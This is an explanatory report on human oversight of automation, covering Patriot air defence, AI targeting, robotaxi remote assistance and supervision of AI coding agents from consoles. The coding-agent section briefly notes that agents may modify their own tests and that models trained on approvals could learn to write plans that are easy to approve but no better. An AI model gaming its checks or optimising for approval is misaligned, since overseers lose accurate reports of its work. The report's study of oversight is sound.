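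He believes a high degree of automation is clearly necessary against many missiles at once, so he does not reject automatic mode. If four ballistic missiles appear together in the earlier example, an operator who has to approve each shot has about 8 seconds for each but needs 28. A crew who distrust the automation and keep interrupting it may lose the city they are defending.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, address the same problem for hypersonic weapons. They prefer "management by consent", in which the automation acts only if the operator agrees, to "management by exception", in which it acts unless she objects, because consent keeps her involved. They drop this preference when there is almost no time to respond, and so concede the main point to supporters of automatic mode. They also want the automation to warn the operator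 clearly as its performance starts to decline, and to hand back functions gradually. Both work for a company that designs such systems.

People can then exercise control earlier, by deciding in advance when the battery may fire. A commander might allow it to engage automatically for the next six hours, only against objects on a steep ballistic path and only in a sector that friendly aircraft have been told to avoid. She can take half an hour to decide and consult the flight planners. Because she is deciding before she has seen the situation, the permission has to be narrow, and someone must revise it if aircraft start to use the sector.

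Decisions made in advance can be as bad as hurried ones. The criteria that classified the Tornado as a missile were chosen long before the flight, to cover weapons from around the world. A limit based on ballistic paths might not have protected the F/A-18 either, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. The safe return corridors proposed by the Defense Science Board might have protected it, if batteries could not fire into them automatically. Under such an arrangement, the crew's most useful job in automatic mode would be to notice when the commander's assumptions no longer hold and switch the mode off. To do this, they would need a current picture of friendly traffic, which crews often lacked in 2003.

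### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the original definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Patriot meets this definition in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode it is semi-autonomous, because an operator authorises the engagement, so changing the mode changes the battery's category. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

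The directive calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if it can engage targets by itself but people can intervene and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. For these weapons, the 2023 text requires the following:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must keep its engagements within the time, area and other limits that they intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions.
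- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, which has to show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The system must pass realistic tests, and its operators must receive suitable training.

People who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

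The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, during sudden or saturation attacks, where the case for automatic mode is strongest.

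The interface rule addresses the kind of confusion Hawley describes in the F/A-18 shootdown. The rule on human judgment is harder to apply because nobody has said how much is appropriate. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control", which developers claimed to meet with little more than a "warm body" at the console. A test of operators under realistic time pressure would be more informative, because it could measure how often they stop a mistaken engagement and how often they stop a correct one.

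*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service. It therefore recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Army improved oversight of Patriot after 2003, so the conditions are not completely fixed. But commanders' attempt to add a safeguard during a war supports the paper's general point.

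The rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his concern that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops. The Patriot shootdowns support that concern, since all three people killed were from the coalition.

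The update was still pending when Tan wrote on 24 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued it by early December, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to the rules. Other policies point towards faster adoption. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth reissued a memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that destroy drones. Planning for a new command followed in December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

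### AI-assisted targeting and the dispute with Anthropic

Air defence crews respond to incoming objects, whereas targeting planners choose what to attack, and they increasingly use AI to search images and intelligence reports for candidates. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" and predicts ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

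A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true of current practice while the doctrine describes future practice. The statement also doesn't specify which decisions are critical. Choosing which hundred buildings a planner looks at may matter more than approving any one of them. The phrase "initiates actions" is also unclear, since it could mean anything from starting a search to starting an attack.

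A related dispute with the AI company Anthropic had become public early in the year. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of 9 January that set out an "AI-first" programme for the Pentagon. One called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, wanted to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

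Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that such weapons might one day prove necessary but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He said the company had offered to help make them more reliable and did not object to partially autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, but it insisted on access for all lawful purposes and said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and some early court rulings favoured each side.

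Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they wanted people involved in decisions to use force, but they disagreed about who should be able to change that. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in force even if the government loosened Directive 3000.09, which the president ordered to be rewritten four months later. The Pentagon's objection was also reasonable, because a supplier is unelected and cannot see the whole military situation. The Patriot shootdowns support caution about a machine's reliability in conditions its designers did not expect, but they are not evidence about who should make the final decision.

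### Is rapid approval control?

An officer who approves every target on a machine's list counts as in the loop under the do-nothing test. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that some officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender nominated, mainly to check that the target was male. Its anonymous sources said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied that it relied on the system in this way and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

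These calculations apply whichever account is true. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve 180 targets an hour. If 10 per cent of the nominations are mistaken, a check for something unrelated to the mistake will let through nearly all 18 of them. If a proper examination takes ten minutes, one officer can approve at most six targets an hour, and examining 180 in that time would take 30 officers.

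An officer who approves an attack quickly can still be in control if she has already studied the target, or if the question is simple and the screen shows the evidence needed to answer it. She must also be free to refuse. An officer who has to explain each rejection, but never an approval, will soon learn that approving is easier. The same problem could arise when one person approves attacks by several drones. Commanders could measure control by putting known mistakes into exercises and counting how many the officers reject, and how many valid targets they reject by accident. If officers approve most of the mistakes, their approval adds little control, though they can still be blamed for the result.

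Patriot crews had to act quickly because the missile, or what they took for one, was already on its way. A planner considering a building usually has no such deadline because the building won't move, and the time pressure comes from the number of targets to review. Some targets do move, and waiting can let a launcher escape and fire again, so commanders may need a faster procedure for those. For the rest, they can limit the number of targets the software proposes each hour to what the available qualified reviewers can handle.

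## Remote operation centres: one operator for many vehicles

Companies that run driverless taxis have far fewer operators than cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 to help a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). This works as long as cars rarely need help and don't all need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars sent requests for help at the same time that some stood still at junctions and blocked traffic. Shneiderman has forecast regional control centres for cars, like those for aircraft, and their operators would face the same problem.

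### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, an operator steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle over a communications link. In remote assistance, the vehicle's software keeps control and sends an operator a query, such as whether a lane is really closed. The operator answers or suggests a path, and the software determines whether and how to follow it.

US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote staff. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot drive the trucks at all (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had used the tool only in training. Tesla replied that its operators may drive a car as a last resort. They can take over at 2 miles an hour or less, and the car then limits them to 10 miles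 an hour.

Low speeds make sense because of the delay on the link. If the picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and her command takes another 150 to come back, a car at 30 miles an hour travels 4 metres during that delay, and her reaction time adds to the distance. At 2 miles an hour, the car travels 27 centimetres during the same delay.

By the do-nothing test, a remote assistant is in-the-loop for whatever the car has asked about and has no part in the rest of the driving. Much then depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Interiano writes that if nobody answers an Aurora truck, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. However, a Waymo car that had asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light in San Francisco waited until it got an answer.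 Waiting is usually safer for the passengers than guessing, but the waiting car can block an ambulance behind it.

The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, casts doubt on this by citing a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, so it can reject a path that would hit a cyclist. But if it requested help because its software couldn't interpret the scene, it has much less information for checking the advice.

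### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots one person can look after her fan-out. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed the idea in the early 2000s. If a vehicle runs unattended for a time $T_u$ and each intervention takes $T_i$, then

$$F = \frac{T_u}{T_i} + 1$$

The time a vehicle runs by itself, divided by the length of an intervention, gives the number of other vehicles an operator can help before the first one needs her again. Adding 1 for the first vehicle gives the total she can serve. If a car runs for 9.5 minutes between half-minute interventions, one operator can serve 20 cars, so a fleet of 100 needs 5 operators. If something shortens the run to 1.5 minutes, one operator can serve only 4 cars, and the same fleet needs 25 operators.

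The formula assumes that each car asks for help at the moment the operator finishes with the previous one. Real requests bunch together, and a queue forms even when there are enough operators on average. The table shows the waits that standard queueing theory gives if 10 requests a minute arrive at random and each takes half a minute on average:

| Operators for 100 cars | Share of time busy | Average wait for an answer |
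|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 83% | 18 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 2 seconds |

A manager who staffed the centre from the fan-out formula alone would therefore choose the only staffing level in the table with too few operators. Adding two operators solves the problem, as long as the average rate of requests from the cars stays the same.

### Experiments with several aircraft

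Much of the evidence on how many vehicles a person can supervise comes from military simulations. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four uncrewed aircraft. The operators performed clearly better in some ways when the automation proposed an action and waited for their consent than when they controlled the aircraft by hand or when the automation acted unless they objected.

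In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets. Operators who handled 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain also concluded that performance drops noticeably once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the table above, a centre with seven operators is already at that limit.

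Cummings and Paul Mitchell then revised the fan-out formula. A vehicle that is waiting for attention is as idle as one that is receiving it, so they added the waiting time $T_w$ to the intervention time:

$$F = \frac{T_u}{T_i + T_w} + 1$$

With a wait of one minute, the operator who could otherwise serve 20 cars can serve only about 7. In a simulation of identical, independent aircraft, including waiting times reduced the operator's predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. The longest delays occurred when operators did not notice that an aircraft needed them. Even when the automation acted unless the operator objected, the reduction was 36 per cent.

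Driverless taxis avoid part of this delay because the car sends the request and software passes it to a free agent, but the car has to detect that it needs help. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars in November after 11 had driven into closed freeway lanes since the start of October. An agent who doesn't watch the cars continuously can prevent such a mistake only if the car requests help first. The fan-out formula omits interventions that operators should have made but didn't.

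One person can supervise far more vehicles by commanding them in groups. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams and colleagues studied field exercises in which a commander assigned tasks to groups within a swarm of ground robots and small drones. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. This is consistent with the Navy experiment, because operators there had to think about individual missiles and targets. The limit depends on how many separate decisions the operator makes, and one decision can cover many vehicles if they all need the same thing.

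### The ratios companies disclose

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, gave enough figures in November 2023 to test the formula. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that assistants were helping its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the company reported about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each car needed help 3 per cent of the time, one assistant could in theory serve 33 cars. An assistant with 17 cars would be busy about half the time, well below Cummings and Guerlain's limit. With 20 cars that each needed help 4 per cent of the time, however, the assistant would be busy 80 per cent of the time.

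Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. This ratio is rough because some of the cars are always parked or charging, and the 70 agents include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its actual ratios were confidential. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in, which Markey's office calls critical information for judging safety.

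Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the human help available per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide 400,000 rides. That averages 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. So the cars do nearly all the driving themselves, though agents could still answer several short questions on each ride.

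Published ratios of remote operators to vehicles are hard to compare. In guidance issued in December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport asked for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in 2025 that it aimed for one remote assistant for every 30 vehicles. The two ratios may refer to different jobs, and an assistant who only answers questions can serve many more cars than an operator who has to watch them.

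The remaining questions can still be hard even as their number falls. Motional, another of the seven companies, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent now, because its cars can now get round them. Bainbridge's argument applies here, since better automation leaves the assistants with the cases that engineers have not yet solved.

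### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages.

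Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, an account of how the day went:

| Approximate time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Cars begin to meet dark traffic lights and cross without notable problems |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
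| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the work of parking or recalling cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark lights, so it overstates how often the confirmation checks failed.

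The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Even if an agent had spent 30 seconds on every crossing, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. Waymo may have had fewer agents in December, and they were also serving other cities, but the calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their total number. The company has not published how many requests came in after 5 p.m. or explained why the surge began then. The sun had set a few minutes earlier and traffic was probably building up, and both may have contributed. Stalled cars would also have blocked others, which then sent requests too.

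Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to lost connections as another possible cause, because the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. If this was the main problem, extra agents would have made little difference. Waymo blames slow answers, and the large share of cars that eventually drove on fits a queue for remote staff somewhat better than a lost connection, although connections can also recover.

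Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's own timeline supports his view. Its cars had been detecting dark traffic lights for five hours before the surge, and the service kept running for almost an hour after it. As at Milford Haven, there had been plenty of time to act before the hectic last few minutes.

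Waymo has since made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark lights rise suddenly, so that staff can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations to cross. One decision can then replace hundreds of confirmations, much as the swarm commander gave one task to a whole group of robots. However, if staff mark the wrong streets, every car on them receives false information. The marking should therefore make a car quicker to act on its own detection of a dark light, without letting it ignore a working one.

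Waymo told the Commission that the San Francisco outage raised no safety or reliability issues for its current rulemaking. That is hard to accept, because the fix is designed for power cuts, and other emergencies will raise different questions. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. After an earthquake, one street may be clear and the next full of rubble, so cars would need individual answers from remote operators at a time when the mobile network might be down. In the same report, Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

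### Why one cause defeats the ratio

Staffing ratios work because requests from different cars usually have nothing to do with one another. In the first fan-out example, each of the 100 cars needs help 5 per cent of the time, so on average 5 need it at once. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 2.2$$

In a fleet of 100 cars, twelve operators, about three standard deviations above average demand, can give every car immediate help more than 99 per cent of the time. A fleet of 1,000 cars needs only about 71 operators for the same protection, rather than 120, because random peaks and lulls tend to cancel out in a large fleet. A growing company can therefore employ fewer operators per car and still answer as quickly on an ordinary day.

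During a power cut, cars request help at the same time for the same reason, so their requests are no longer independent. If half of each fleet requests help in one minute, the smaller fleet's 12 operators have about four requests each, while the larger fleet's 71 have about seven. The larger fleet falls further behind because its managers had relied on requests being independent to assign fewer operators per car.

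The queue also lasts as long as the cause does. Take the centre with 7 operators for 100 cars, and suppose that dark lights cut the unattended time from 9.5 minutes to 1.5. The operators can answer 14 requests a minute. At any moment, about $14 \times 1.5 = 21$ cars are driving and 7 are getting help, which leaves

$$100 - 21 - 7 = 72$$

cars standing still, each for about 5 minutes. The operators are working as fast as before, and each car is following a sensible rule. But the centre needs 25 people and has 7, and it can't find another 18 trained people on a Saturday evening.

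A car that stops and requests help when its software is uncertain is easy to predict, but the fleet was harder to predict because its behaviour depended on how many cars needed help at once and how many agents were free. Waymo's agents take the next request from a shared pool rather than following particular cars, so an agent could answer dozens of requests correctly without being responsible for noticing that they had the same cause. Someone else has to watch the whole fleet, just as traffic managers in aviation watch the flow of traffic while controllers keep aircraft apart.

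That person's decisions can depend on where the cars have stopped. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. This is difficult in a system that treats each car as independent. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front does.

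Companies can also reduce the number of requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more assistants or transfer work to another centre. Taking fewer bookings reduces the assistants' workload, much as the FAA's ground stop reduced the workload of controllers. If Waymo had stopped new rides at 5:05 instead of 5:55, fewer cars would probably have been in the area without power when the queue was at its worst. But Waymo would have lost 50 minutes of fares, and some people would have had no ride home during the blackout.

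### Wuhan and later stoppages

*Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted one evening because of what the police called a "system malfunction". More remote assistants would not have solved this stoppage. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but no one came. The police reported no injuries.

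If a car's driving system fails, a roadside crew may have to go to it, and each crew, like each remote operator, can handle only a limited number of cars. Ten crews that each need 20 minutes per car, including the drive, would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to clear 100 cars. They would also have to get through the jam the cars had caused. If there are only enough crews for one or two breakdowns at a time, they give passengers very little protection from a fault in software that the whole fleet shares.

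*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes another way Waymo cars became immobilised. In a holiday traffic jam in July 2026, cars ran out of battery while idling and blocked traffic for hours. Remote advice can't move a car with a flat battery, but a falling charge is easy to predict. A supervisor who sees many cars with low batteries in the same jam could stop sending more cars in and direct those that can still move to the kerb.

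### Rules for remote operation in 2026

Among US states with a large robotaxi service, California regulates remote operation in the most detail. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules on 28 April 2026. A California State Assembly background paper (2026) calls this the most significant revision of the rules since driverless testing began in 2018. The new rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a special permit, while assistants need a valid driving licence. Both must meet training standards. An earlier draft would have required permits for both.

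Other parts of the rules deal with emergencies and stalled cars:

- Local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, according to Automotive Fleet.
- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports.
- Companies have to report immobilised vehicles and system failures. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in, when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

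Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. They would have been useful in San Francisco at 5 p.m., when officials could have cleared the dark area without waiting for Waymo to decide. They help less once cars are stuck, because the cars may be unable to leave even if the company sends the order within two minutes. The power to limit a fleet's size may matter more, since the DMV could use it to restrict a company to the number of cars its staff can support in an emergency.

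The US has no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey plans a bill that would cover where assistants work, their qualifications, the delay on the link and what companies must report, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. His report emphasises the delay and the fact that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local driving licences. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. That difference would matter a great deal for remote driving, but for a stationary car that needs guidance it hardly matters compared with the time spent waiting for an agent. The shortest stop included in the San Francisco count lasted two minutes, 480 times the longer delay.

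A federal rule could instead require companies to report how long cars wait for an answer, including on their worst days, because a monthly average can hide a surge of requests just as it can hide an alarm flood. Regulators could also ask each company to simulate half its cars in a city requesting help within the same five minutes, and to show how many would block a road and for how long. A fixed ratio of operators to cars would be easier to check, but Waymo could have met a generous ratio on 20 December and still had a queue.

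## Supervising software agents from a console

Programmers who use AI coding agents work rather like Waymo's remote staff, overseeing several machines that run by themselves, any of which may stop with a question. A software agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result. Its user supervises it through a console, which may be a purpose-built dashboard or a few text windows.

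For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who often ran agents in parallel, most commonly three at once. Ten had arranged their windows to see every agent at a glance. Some watched for a small spinning symbol to stop, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer for some time.

### The parts of a console

Long and colleagues then built a fuller console. Its dashboard sorts tasks into done, running and next. Each task has a card showing the files its agent has touched and a one-line summary of progress. The card is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when the agent needs attention, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The display updates about every 2.5 seconds, roughly as often as a grid control room's. The user can open a longer summary or answer the agent in its own window.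 Before any work starts, another part of the tool flags tasks that would change the same file, much as a conflict probe compares flight plans.

| Part | On an agent console | In a plant control room |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | Jobs that change from hour to hour | The same vessels and pumps every day |
| Action log | Commands, file changes and test results, mixed with the agent's own explanations | Instrument readings, alarms and operators' commands |
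| Approval request | A pause before an action, until the user answers | Rare in routine control, though some procedures wait for an operator to confirm a step |
| Stop button | Halts the agent, possibly halfway through a change | Shuts the process down in an order that engineers worked out beforehand |

Approval requests put the user in the loop. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. A plant's feedback loops move valves all day without an operator's approval, so a new Claude Code user has more say over each action than a plant operator does, but gets much less help in deciding which actions to worry about.

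The dashboard's colours show which agents are working, waiting or finished, but they don't rank the waiting ones by what is at stake. A question about an error message and a request to delete customer records could both turn a card yellow. A plant would give the deletion request a higher priority, and its alarm rationalisation team might have removed the error-message question altogether.

Consoles for software agents also lack an agreed normal state to check against. An operator knows that her vessel should be at 180 degrees, but a change of 400 lines of code may be right for one job and alarming for another. Tests provide part of a standard, because code that passed yesterday should still pass today. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that agents may modify their own tests. How long a task takes is another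 clue. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed would investigate a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes and was still running after ten.

Anyone can supervise software agents from a console, whereas reactor operators and air traffic controllers have to prove their competence before they work alone. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a working healthcare platform. She could not have written the code herself and could not realistically read all of it, so she had to control the work in other ways. An untrained supervisor is fine for a hobby project, but a healthcare platform can harm people who never chose to rely on it.

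### From approving to interrupting

Approving every action soon becomes tedious. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single task. At a normal reading speed of 238 words a minute, the text alone takes over 13 minutes to read. Someone who assigned 20 tasks a day would have four and a half hours of reading and up to 240 actions to approve. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

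Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive sessions with Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. These approval figures come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They do so in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

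Many users therefore switch from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision as they gain experience, though even experienced users still approve some actions by hand in most sessions. They can make the switch themselves by changing a setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its capabilities. Claude Code leaves much of that choice to the user, whereas a plant operator would normally need engineers' approval to remove a confirmation step.

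The higher rate of interruption doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but once she has turned the requests off, she has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The experienced group is also unusual, since anyone who reached 750 sessions by February, when the study came out, had averaged about five a day. Anthropic suggests, in the text that The Greek Courier reprinted, that some people may be adjusting the default simply because they prefer more independence.

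Anthropic also reports that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, or the staff may have caught fewer of them. To tell which, someone would have to count the mistakes the staff missed, as with the FAA's traffic software.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most supervision still happens in short exchanges. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September and early January. A user who returns after 45 minutes has a lot to catch up on. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Checking in at milestones seems a sensible compromise, provided the agent takes no irreversible step between them.

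### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues tested their dashboard on 16 developers at their company. Each developer worked for 20 minutes on one project with the dashboard and 20 minutes on another without it. The order varied between participants. Each project consisted of six small jobs.

| Average per developer | Without the dashboard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
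| Jobs finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The developers finished jobs 63 per cent faster and said that tracking the agents took less effort. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful when they tried to redirect an agent. They also didn't have to review the code, so the experiment measured how quickly agents finish work under light supervision but not how many mistakes a person with four agents would catch.

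Other experiments suggest she would catch fewer than she thinks. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display for agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf. With it, people found errors faster and became more confident in their judgements, but not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

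Sheridan distinguishes definite beliefs from correct ones. A tidier console can easily make users' beliefs more definite without making them more correct, so its designers should measure how many errors users catch as well as how much they like the console.

*Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026), written by a practitioner, advises people to find their own limit for parallel agents and cites another programmer's experience that running four can exhaust a person by 11 a.m. The fan-out formula can't determine that limit, because an agent may go wrong without asking any questions.

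### Oversight and lost skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseers lose attention and critical judgement as well as knowledge of the work, and that developers worsen the problem by judging agents on speed and completed tasks while leaving oversight to users who lack the means to do it well.

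Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies commonly train models on people's reactions, and a tired user may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If training counts her approval as a success, later models may produce plans that are easier to approve but no better, and she will examine them even less. They don't show that this has happened, but the mechanism is plausible wherever companies treat approval as proof of good work.

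Their evidence for lost skill is uneven. Some of it concerns doctors performing colonoscopies or people writing essays with a chatbot, and some consists of users' own accounts. A more relevant experiment, cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, found that coding agents helped people with a first task but left them understanding the code less. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent. This is good evidence that people lose track of a particular program, but weaker evidence on whether an experienced programmer's general skill fades. Researchers would have to follow programmers for years to establish that.

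*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studied 17 developers. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the developers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and they mostly delegated small tasks that they could check afterwards. Shortcuts that work for such tasks may fail on jobs that take an agent several hours.

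Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. The difference is real, but people could still adapt, and Anthropic's experienced users have already changed how they supervise. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They argue that an explanation still needs an alert reader, and that an interface can't by itself fix fatigue from long sessions.

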